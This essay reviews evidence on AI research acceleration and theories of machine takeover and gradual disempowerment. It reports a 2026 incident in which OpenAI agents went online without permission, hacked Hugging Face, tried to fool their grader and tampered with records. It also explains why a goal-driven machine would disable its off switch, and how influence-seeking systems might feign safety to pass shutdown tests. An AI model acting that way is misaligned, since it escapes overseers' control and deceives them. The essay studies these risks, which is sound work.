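The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR. It estimates how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that a model completes half the time. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports estimates of about four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, three hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

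The last figure is so uncertain that it fits both a steady trend and a dramatic acceleration. METR's confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks and the test had too few left for it to fail. A rise from 3 hours to 5 in six months would mean that the length doubles about every eight months, while a rise to 66 would mean that it doubles about every six weeks.

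Anthropic's next model, Claude Mythos Preview, reached about sixteen hours, the most METR can measure with these tasks. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, pointed out that METR could still distinguish the best models if it required an 80 per cent success rate. He also objected that the tasks are all in software, so the results are little evidence of general intelligence.

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into a single Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Marcus noted that even Mythos was not far off the trend. Public models have therefore improved quickly but fairly steadily. In September, Chan and his co-authors, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, still described recent progress as "largely steady".

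METR, however, found a speed-up when it looked at unreleased models. Anthropic gave it access to internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR published its report on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After allowing for other sources of uncertainty, METR thought the true speed-up might be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

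The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* why Epoch's trend can still look steady. Someone who counts only public models can see one jump at Mythos and an otherwise constant pace. Before METR included the newest internal models, Anthropic's own estimates were also lower, at 1.5 or more in September and then 1.7.

METR's figure has serious limits. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most useful, saying it could help other developers, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast.

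In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared forecasts with OpenAI's records of the research tasks its models complete in practice. From June to October 2026, the length of tasks the models could complete at an 80 per cent success rate grew much more slowly than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario would predict. Real tasks are messier than test tasks, and people may disagree about whether an AI has done them well.

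These measurements are good evidence of fast growth and weaker evidence that growth at Anthropic has recently sped up. They don't show a sudden capability gain. Two years' progress in one year is fast, but Yudkowsky expected the gain to take weeks or hours. Smooth curves are also a poor guide to where progress ends up. Fisher and Severini recall that in 1909 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction to predict that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

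### Whether the loop sustains itself

AI systems now do much of the work of building AI. Chan and his co-authors report that AI wrote a few per cent of the approved code at Anthropic in January 2025 and over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings.

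AI can do a large share of the work without making the whole much faster. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest no faster than before, the whole would go at most 1.35 times as fast. For a speed-up of 1.9, AI would have to help with the remaining work too. Anthropic's staff told METR that it does, and that AI mostly assists researchers rather than replacing them.

METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI, but had little confidence in that figure. It was more confident that faster growth in computing was not the cause. Computing did keep growing, however, and an acceleration sustains itself only if progress would keep speeding up without additional people or chips. No laboratory has tried holding both fixed to see whether it would.

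Cunningham and his co-authors therefore estimated how strong the loop would have to be. They multiplied three quantities:

return to research × research gained per unit of AI ability × AI ability gained per unit of efficiency

If the product is more than 1, the acceleration sustains itself. They put the first quantity at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been tripling each year. They put the third at 6.5, based on the relation between Epoch's index and computing power. For the acceleration to sustain itself, the second must then be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on Epoch's index has to make research more than about 15 per cent more productive.

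Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers said AI made them four times as productive, which works out at about 9 per cent a point. The economists thought fourfold was very likely too high, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Productivity gain over 16 points | Gain per point | Share of the 15 per cent needed |
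|---|---|---|
| **1.4 times** | 2% | about a seventh |
| **2 times** | 4% | under a third |
| **4 times** | 9% | three-fifths |
| **9.4 times** | 15% | all of it |

The first two rows use the range that technical workers gave in a METR survey. They help explain why sceptics think the loop is much weaker than the economists' figure suggests. Naam used his own model in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* and concluded that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. At the other extreme, some Anthropic employees said in informal polls in October that the latest model let them work up to twelve times as fast. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally.

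The return to research is uncertain too. Chan and his co-authors cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three areas of AI research. At 1.9, the threshold falls from 15 to about 8 per cent a point, slightly below the economists' estimate of 9. With that return and the engineers' fourfold gain, the loop would already sustain itself, but with a return of 1 and a gain of 1.4 it would be far from doing so. Chan's team thought AI had not yet reached the threshold but was probably approaching it.

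They also considered what would happen after full automation. A single leading company could then use its computing power to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands it employs today. If returns stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else slowed the work, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half, so what now takes a year would take about five weeks. That would be a sudden gain in capability, at least relative to institutions that need a year to pass a law.

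But several things might slow or prevent an intelligence explosion. An explosion driven by software alone looks impossible if experiments need proportionally more computing as models grow, and researchers don't know whether they do. The supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the present pace after 2028, so developers will need other data. AI can generate and check its own exercises in mathematics and programming, but getting new data in biology still means waiting for cells to grow.

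AI might also speed up only part of the work and then stop. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, even a perfect engineer can make it at most twice as fast. METR tried six AI models on a small training program that people had already made 33 times faster in 82 steps. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the models made only small further improvements with a budget of up to $10,000 each. Human contributors needed about 16 hours for each extra one per cent, so the program was no longer easy for anyone to improve.

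The most recent estimate puts the chance of a software explosion close to even. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (27 October 2026), Tadepalli argues that AI must both become able to do more research tasks and use less computing on the tasks it can already do. Progress of one kind can't make up for a lack of the other. He thinks AI is probably taking on new tasks fast enough but that efficiency progress is close to the threshold, and the explosion happened in 49 per cent of his simulations. This figure reflects the ranges he put into the model, and the rate of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty. Two of the economists likewise said in a METR note (2026) on their paper that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

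In 2001, many people could dismiss the idea of a sudden jump in capability. Dismissing it now would be unreasonable, but so would treating it as settled and leaving out everything that could happen without it.

### Rule by machines that have stopped improving

Wiener's argument is about how fast a machine acts, so it doesn't require the machine to get smarter quickly. A missile system that took fifty years to build and never improved afterwards could still launch its missiles before its operators understood why.

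Something similar happened in July 2026, after OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 agents separate hacking exercises. According to Chan and his co-authors, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to tamper with records of what they had done. The attack ended on 13 July, but OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Its staff could have stopped the agents, but like the operators Wiener described, they found out too late. The agents were skilled hackers, but they didn't need to be able to design their successors to do any of this.

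Cade's superhuman machine doesn't have to keep improving either. A nation could gain an advantage by following the same machine's advice for decades, and its rivals would feel the same pressure to follow their own machines.

Slow progress gives rivals time to punish a nation that delegates first, but they have to notice that it has done so. In the repeated version of Cade's game, suppose leaders value each year's result at nine-tenths of the previous year's. A nation then does better by holding back than by secretly delegating if it could enjoy its advantage for no more than six years before the other side responded. If it could hide the delegation for seven years, it would do better to delegate.

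Other nations would easily notice a sudden handover of the missiles, but satellites couldn't detect a slow one, in which generals might accept the machine's advice 60 per cent of the time this year and 65 per cent the next. Slower progress therefore makes Cade's trap easier to escape only if nations can inspect one another's ministries.

### What would settle the question

The clearest test of a self-sustaining loop would be to hold a laboratory's staff and chips constant and time each equal gain in ability. If the gains came faster and faster, the loop would be sustaining itself. Companies don't want to run this experiment, but a shortage of electricity or money might stop their computing power from growing anyway. Naam would be wrong if progress then kept speeding up, while an immediate slowdown would mean that the economists' threshold was still some way off.

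In the meantime, Cunningham and his co-authors want companies to publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Chan and his co-authors want governments to require such reports. The reports would need to cover unreleased models, since the acceleration at Anthropic was hardly visible without them. To judge whether a single project could outpace the rest of the world, readers would also need to compare different companies' unreleased models.

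None of these measurements would test Wiener's fear. To test it, an army or a company would have to record how long its staff take to find out what their machines have done, and compare this with how long the machines need to do serious harm. A ministry could test its dependence on its planning system more simply, by switching the system off for a week each year and seeing whether officials can still do the work.

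## One agent that takes power, or many systems that are given it?

Besides speed, AI risk writing usually assumes a single dangerous agent with aims of its own. In the older accounts, people hand over decisions a few at a time, often to machines that have no aims. The accounts differ in how many machines there are and in whether anyone agreed to give them power. These differences don't always go together. Colossus, for example, was a single machine, but a president gave it control of the missiles.

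### Why a single agent was easier to study

Decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, gave authors a ready-made model of an agent. In the 1940s von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if they had given each outcome a number, multiplied it by the outcome's probability, and taken the option with the highest total. The proof doesn't depend on what the chooser is made of, so an author can apply it to a machine that nobody has built.

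The model also predicts a lot from few assumptions. Imagine a machine whose only goal is to finish a canal. It has a 95 per cent chance of finishing if it keeps running, but there is a 20 per cent chance that its owners will switch it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, its chance of success is 0.8 × 0.95, or 76 per cent. If disabling the switch takes time and so lowers its chance to 90 per cent, it should still disable the switch. The calculation is the same if the goal is to cure malaria, so an author can predict resistance without knowing the machine's goal, provided that the machine reasons this way and can reach the switch.

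Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gave a detailed version of the argument about such machines. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy and persuasion, and they make and carry out plans to achieve objectives.

But the owners of the canal machine appear in the calculation only as a 20 per cent chance of interruption. They have no competitors, and it makes no difference whether they fear the machine or voted to install it. Nor does it matter whether an official signs away his powers or has them stolen, because either way he is no longer an obstacle. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, recognises that people might deploy AI so widely that they can no longer understand or shape the world. He calls this possibility worthy of reflection but confines his paper to machines that actively seize power.

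Stuart Russell wrote that his 2019 model of people and their machines treated each side "monolithically". Four years later Critch and Russell wrote that this was not enough. Their example of what it misses is the flash crash of 2010, when trading programs from many companies interacted and cut the value of American shares by more than a trillion dollars in minutes. People were able to reverse the damage, but nobody could have prevented it by looking for a single program designed to cause a crash.

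### Christiano and Critch

Paul Christiano had already moved away from the single agent in *What failure looks like* (2019), where he argued that a powerful, malicious machine taking its creators by surprise was probably the wrong picture. He expected trouble to come first from machines that learn by trial and error to achieve goals people can measure. A machine can learn this way how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether Alice would help create the society Bob wants. As such machines take over more work, investors might still own profitable companies while their advisers only make them feel that their money is doing something.

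In the second half of the post, Christiano supposes that training also produces some systems that seek influence. These would do well in training, because being useful is a good way to gain influence. They would stop being useful once people depended so much on automation that society could not recover if much of it failed together. For example, a system might keep 1 unit of influence by behaving well, while rebelling would get it 10 if people failed to recover and nothing if they recovered. It would do better to behave until the chance of people failing to recover passed one in ten. Years of good behaviour would therefore be poor evidence that the system was safe.

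Machines do seize power in this half of the story, but only because people have already delegated so much to them. Christiano also describes a version without an obvious disaster, in which military leaders one day give an order and nothing happens. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he compared the systems to 100 billion employees who do all of humanity's work. He said people would eventually be unable to reverse the arrangement because almost everyone doing anything in the world, machines included, would oppose it.

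Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, also left out the scheming machine. His *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) is about "multipolar" worlds, which have several powerful actors instead of one. He used "robust agent-agnostic process" to mean a process that continues no matter who carries out the steps. When a group walks to a restaurant, for example, it hardly matters who is in front, and if one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up.

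Critch told the same story of automated companies several times with different details. In one version software replaces managers first, and in another it replaces engineers first. Banks fall behind in the first version, but in a third they automate and keep up. Countries that regulate strictly lose business to those that don't. Each time, the companies end up trading mainly with one another, nobody can stop them, and they use up the land, water and air that people need. Critch concluded that aligning or shutting down one company would not be enough, because competition would put another in its place. He wanted people to reduce the competitive pressure as well as improve the machines. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped him with the idea, explained that the structure of a market, including its monopolies, unions and regulators, may explain such a failure better than any one firm's conduct.

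Competition alone doesn't explain the ending of Critch's scenario, though. A fully automated company that faithfully served its shareholders could trade just as fast and pay them the profits, and they would not want it to use up the oxygen. Critch's companies use up the oxygen because their real objectives are large networks of numbers that nobody can read. So his scenario also requires badly designed machines, though none of them has to plan a takeover.

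### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues turned stories like these into a general argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They think economies, cultures and states mostly serve people because these systems can't run without human work and thought. Voting and boycotts help too, but they matter less than this dependence, which is easy to overlook because it has always existed. AI could remove it without any sudden jump in ability.

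The paper begins with the economy. Wages have made up about 60 per cent of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending now makes up about 70. In its account, companies that let AI make decisions outcompete those that insist on human oversight, which then have to follow or fail. People stop training for work they expect machines to do, which makes the machines more necessary. As wages shrink as a share of the economy, households have less of the money, and companies have less reason to make what households want.

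People could get richer while losing economic influence. If the economy grew tenfold while household spending fell from 70 to 14 per cent of the total, households could buy twice as much as before but would matter much less as customers. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if machines bid up the price of necessities such as land and energy. If those prices rose fourfold, households could afford only half as much of them as they can now. Rising pay would not be a reliable sign of safety either, because in a simplified model that the paper adapts from work by two economists, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

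In culture, ideas have always needed people to spread them. This limits the harm they can do, since a belief that ruins a community tends to disappear with it. Machines that write, recommend and read most of what circulates could keep such a belief going without the people it harms. A small early case is Sydney, a volatile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and models from other companies could later adopt the character after a few lines of prompting.

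The state also needs people, as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that lives on AI profits to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. Soldiers and police sometimes refuse orders, and governments have to allow for that, but automated forces might never refuse. Machines could also draft and interpret laws that people can't follow without a machine's help. Elections might continue, with politicians asking an AI which laws to pass and what the existing ones mean.

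The comparison with oil states is suggestive but not decisive. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, so a government's source of income doesn't determine how it treats people. But Norway was already a democracy by then, and its government still needs Norwegians to run the country.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that one institution may not rescue the others. A government could tax automated companies and pay everyone an income. That would solve the economic problem, but citizens would then depend on the government for money, and the government would no longer need their taxes. Protecting culture by law would likewise give the state more power over what people believe. They suggest measuring how many large corporate decisions AI makes, strengthening democratic procedures, and requiring AI systems to be understandable, but admit that nobody has a concrete plan likely to work.

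### Whether they had read the cyberneticians

The 2025 paper has a long list of references, but it cites neither Wiener, Cade nor any other cybernetic author. It draws on economics, political history and the study of cultural evolution, and quotes Bostrom's 2002 remarks on whimpers as a forerunner. Christiano wrote that none of his concerns was novel, but he did not say who had raised them before.

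Critch describes competition as a "control loop" that keeps the world on course towards faster production. This is a cybernetic idea, but any engineer knows the phrase. As sources he names sociologists and Charles Perrow's book *Normal Accidents* (1984), on failures in tightly connected systems. He does mention one older story of machine rule, Philip K. Dick's "Autofac" (1955), in which automatic factories go on using up resources after a war and the survivors struggle to stop them.

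Critch and Russell had read more widely by 2023, and they name Butler, Wiener and Good in a paragraph of history. But they cite Butler only for recognising the risk early in fiction, and don't connect him with their argument about dependence. They also say that overseeing an automated economy will probably take a new discipline that unifies control theory, operations research, economics, law and political theory. Cybernetics had already been quite like that before it lost its funding. Stafford Beer came to it from operations research, and Deutsch had applied feedback to politics by 1963. Critch and Russell seem to have worked most of this out afresh.

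### Objections and replies

Some critics expect well-designed AI to solve the problem. A reader of *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* proposed corrigible machines, which accept correction and act as parts of something larger rather than as independent agents. Kulveit and colleagues reply that institutions can drift away from people's interests even if every machine follows its instructions exactly. For example, a procurement system that works perfectly for its ministry strengthens that ministry, whether or not the ministry serves the public.

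This disagreement is partly about who owns the machines. The critics would have a strong case if everyone had a loyal AI as capable as a government's, and the paper itself lists AI delegates for ordinary people among its remedies. But if ministries and large companies have the best machines, their loyalty to their owners makes things worse for everyone else.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* goes further and argues that handing decisions to aligned AI could be very good, because people are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that refusing could be a grave mistake. Susan Calvin took much the same view of Asimov's Machines. The post may be right, but people who hand over decisions need a way to find out later if they were wrong about the machine, and to do something about it.

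The same post asks why people couldn't deal with these problems as they emerge, and guesses that such outcomes are ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Kulveit answered critics in general in a personal essay, *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*. He thinks they keep moving the hard part of the problem to whichever institution is not under discussion, expecting the state to fix the economy and voters to fix the state. This is a fair complaint about some proposals, but it doesn't show that the state would fail.

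In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, drew a comparison with the English aristocracy. Aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and could see the Industrial Revolution happening, yet most of the new wealth went to others. Kings went from absolute power to being figureheads. The comparison makes it believable that powerful people can lose their position without a battle. It also slightly weakens the paper's case, because the aristocrats and kings who lost influence this way suffered relative disempowerment by other people and mostly stayed comfortable.

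In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the Czech philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that accounts like this one include only feedback that makes the danger worse, and leave out people who organise, strike or fight back. People act on what they believe is coming, just as savers who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Expecting powerful AI could therefore cause a great upheaval before the AI exists, which he calls a social singularity.

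Jedlička overstates his case, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss corrections. They argue that these would weaken or backfire, but give little evidence that people would fail to resist. Soviet ministries, for example, blocked Glushkov's network for selfish reasons, and nobody had to foresee the dangers of machine rule. Resistance may also come too late to be peaceful. In one of Critch's versions, governments can't shut the companies down without starting a civil war against the people who depend on them.

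### An explosion that needs a government

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and three colleagues published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. It combines both ideas of machine rule. An American company automates its research, and each model helps to build a better one within months. The company then finds signs that its best model is deceiving it. A Chinese rival is close behind, so a small committee of executives and officials votes to keep using the model. The model then designs a successor loyal to itself.

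So far this is Good's loop, except that the machine is disloyal. But people give the successor its army. It becomes a trusted adviser to the American government, and the United States and China build robot factories and automated weapons because each fears the other, much as Cade expected with his mechanical ministers. The American and Chinese machines later agree on a joint successor, as Colossus and Guardian did. Once this joint successor has enough robots to manage without people, it kills them.

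In another ending to the story, the committee slows down and builds a machine that obeys it. Humanity survives, but a handful of people control the most powerful technology in the world. This is similar to Wiener's worry that a small group could use machines to increase its control over everyone else.

The scenario can't show whether the superintelligence needs the generals to supply its weapons. If they refused, it might find another way to get them. If it did need the generals, a rule against automating armies would reduce the risk as much as a good deal of research on the machine's goals.

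### Cases from recent years

The accounts so far fit into a table once the number of machines is separate from how they get power.

| | Machines take power | People give it to them |
|---|---|---|
| **One machine** | Yudkowsky's superintelligence, which outwits its builders | Colossus |
| **Many machines** | Christiano's influence-seekers, after people have come to depend on them | Critch's companies; gradual disempowerment |

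*AI 2027* moves from the right-hand column to the left, and real cases don't always stay in one cell either.

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced an AI called Diella as a member of his cabinet and said it would make public tenders free of corruption. Since that January, Diella had been an assistant on the government's website, helping people find services and obtain documents. The president's decree made Rama himself responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so the legal authority stayed with a person. The government planned to move decisions about tenders to Diella step by step and gave no details of how people would supervise it.

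Diella, a website assistant with a minister's title, has taken no power and been given little. It would amount to machine government if it chose who won contracts and officials could not explain or overturn its choices. Even then, whoever set the criteria could steer the contracts and blame the machine, as Kalfon warned French officials might do with their files.

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of governments refusing to delegate decisions to AI. In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was not a treaty and provided for no inspections. The following month Congress made it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear orders.

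These commitments rule out Colossus, but not a danger that Critch illustrated with two versions of a "flash war". In one, a country's warning system, which retaliates automatically, malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. In the other, people control the response, with public instructions to retaliate if the system reports an attack. When it malfunctions, they decide to retaliate solely because of its report, and everyone dies.

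In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly reported a missile warning as a false alarm because he doubted the system. A useful agreement would protect that kind of doubt, for example by requiring a second source of warning that doesn't rely on the same software.

Ordinary military command has moved further towards delegation. The American Maven system combines satellite images, drone video and other data to point out possible targets to officers, and NATO bought a version in 2025. The Israeli magazine +972 reported in April 2024 that a program called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said analysts examined each target independently.

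If the magazine's report is accurate, the officers formally approved the targets but in practice left the choice to the machine. An army could test for this by adding known mistakes to the machine's recommendations and checking whether its officers approve them as readily as the rest.

### The agents of July 2026

The attack on Hugging Face fits the usual categories least well because nobody gave the agents permission and no single agent was in control. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the shared message board took part. They sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week.

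Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test, so they looked for a way to deceive the program that would mark their work. They apparently attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. They tried to tamper with their records because they expected the program to check how they had got their answers, though OpenAI hadn't included that check.

The agents organised themselves elaborately. One founded the board, and another, which arrived about ten hours later, became a leading coordinator and assigned work to hundreds of others, which often passed parts of it on. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would help the others. But the coordinator was far from running everything, since it sent only about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods.

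This was seizure in a limited sense, since the agents took access that no one had granted and knew the attack was outside their assigned tasks. But they were trying to get a passing mark, and METR's findings show no sign that they were trying to govern anything. The attack was also closer to Critch's walkers than to a single mastermind, because agents came and went while the work continued. However, the agents ran on a small number of models and had nearly the same objective, so someone could reasonably describe them as one or two minds in many copies.

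One of the investigators, giving a personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot and perhaps the last. Christiano had pointed out in 2019 that people who are good at stopping small failures may never get a medium-sized warning. METR had over a thousand very long transcripts to examine in the investigation, so its staff had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable.

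### How to tell taking from giving

Switching off a ministry's planning system for a week would also help show whether the system is taking power or was given it. If it resists, it is trying to take power. If it complies, people had only delegated power to it, and they can delegate again on better terms as long as the ministry can manage without it.

Critch's restaurant suggests another experiment, replacing the machine while leaving everything around it unchanged. A ministry could give the same job to a model from a different company. If the new model also ends up making decisions that no official checks, the ministry needs to change its own procedures. OpenAI could rerun its hacking exercises with other models, and separately with the original models and only possible tasks. If other models behaved well on impossible tasks, the fault would lie mostly with the original ones. If the original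 models behaved well once every task was possible, the pressure of the test would have mattered a great deal.

The week-long test has a serious gap, however. Officials would record a success if they tested one of Christiano's influence-seekers while it still expected people to cope without it, because it would let them switch it off rather than lose everything by resisting early.
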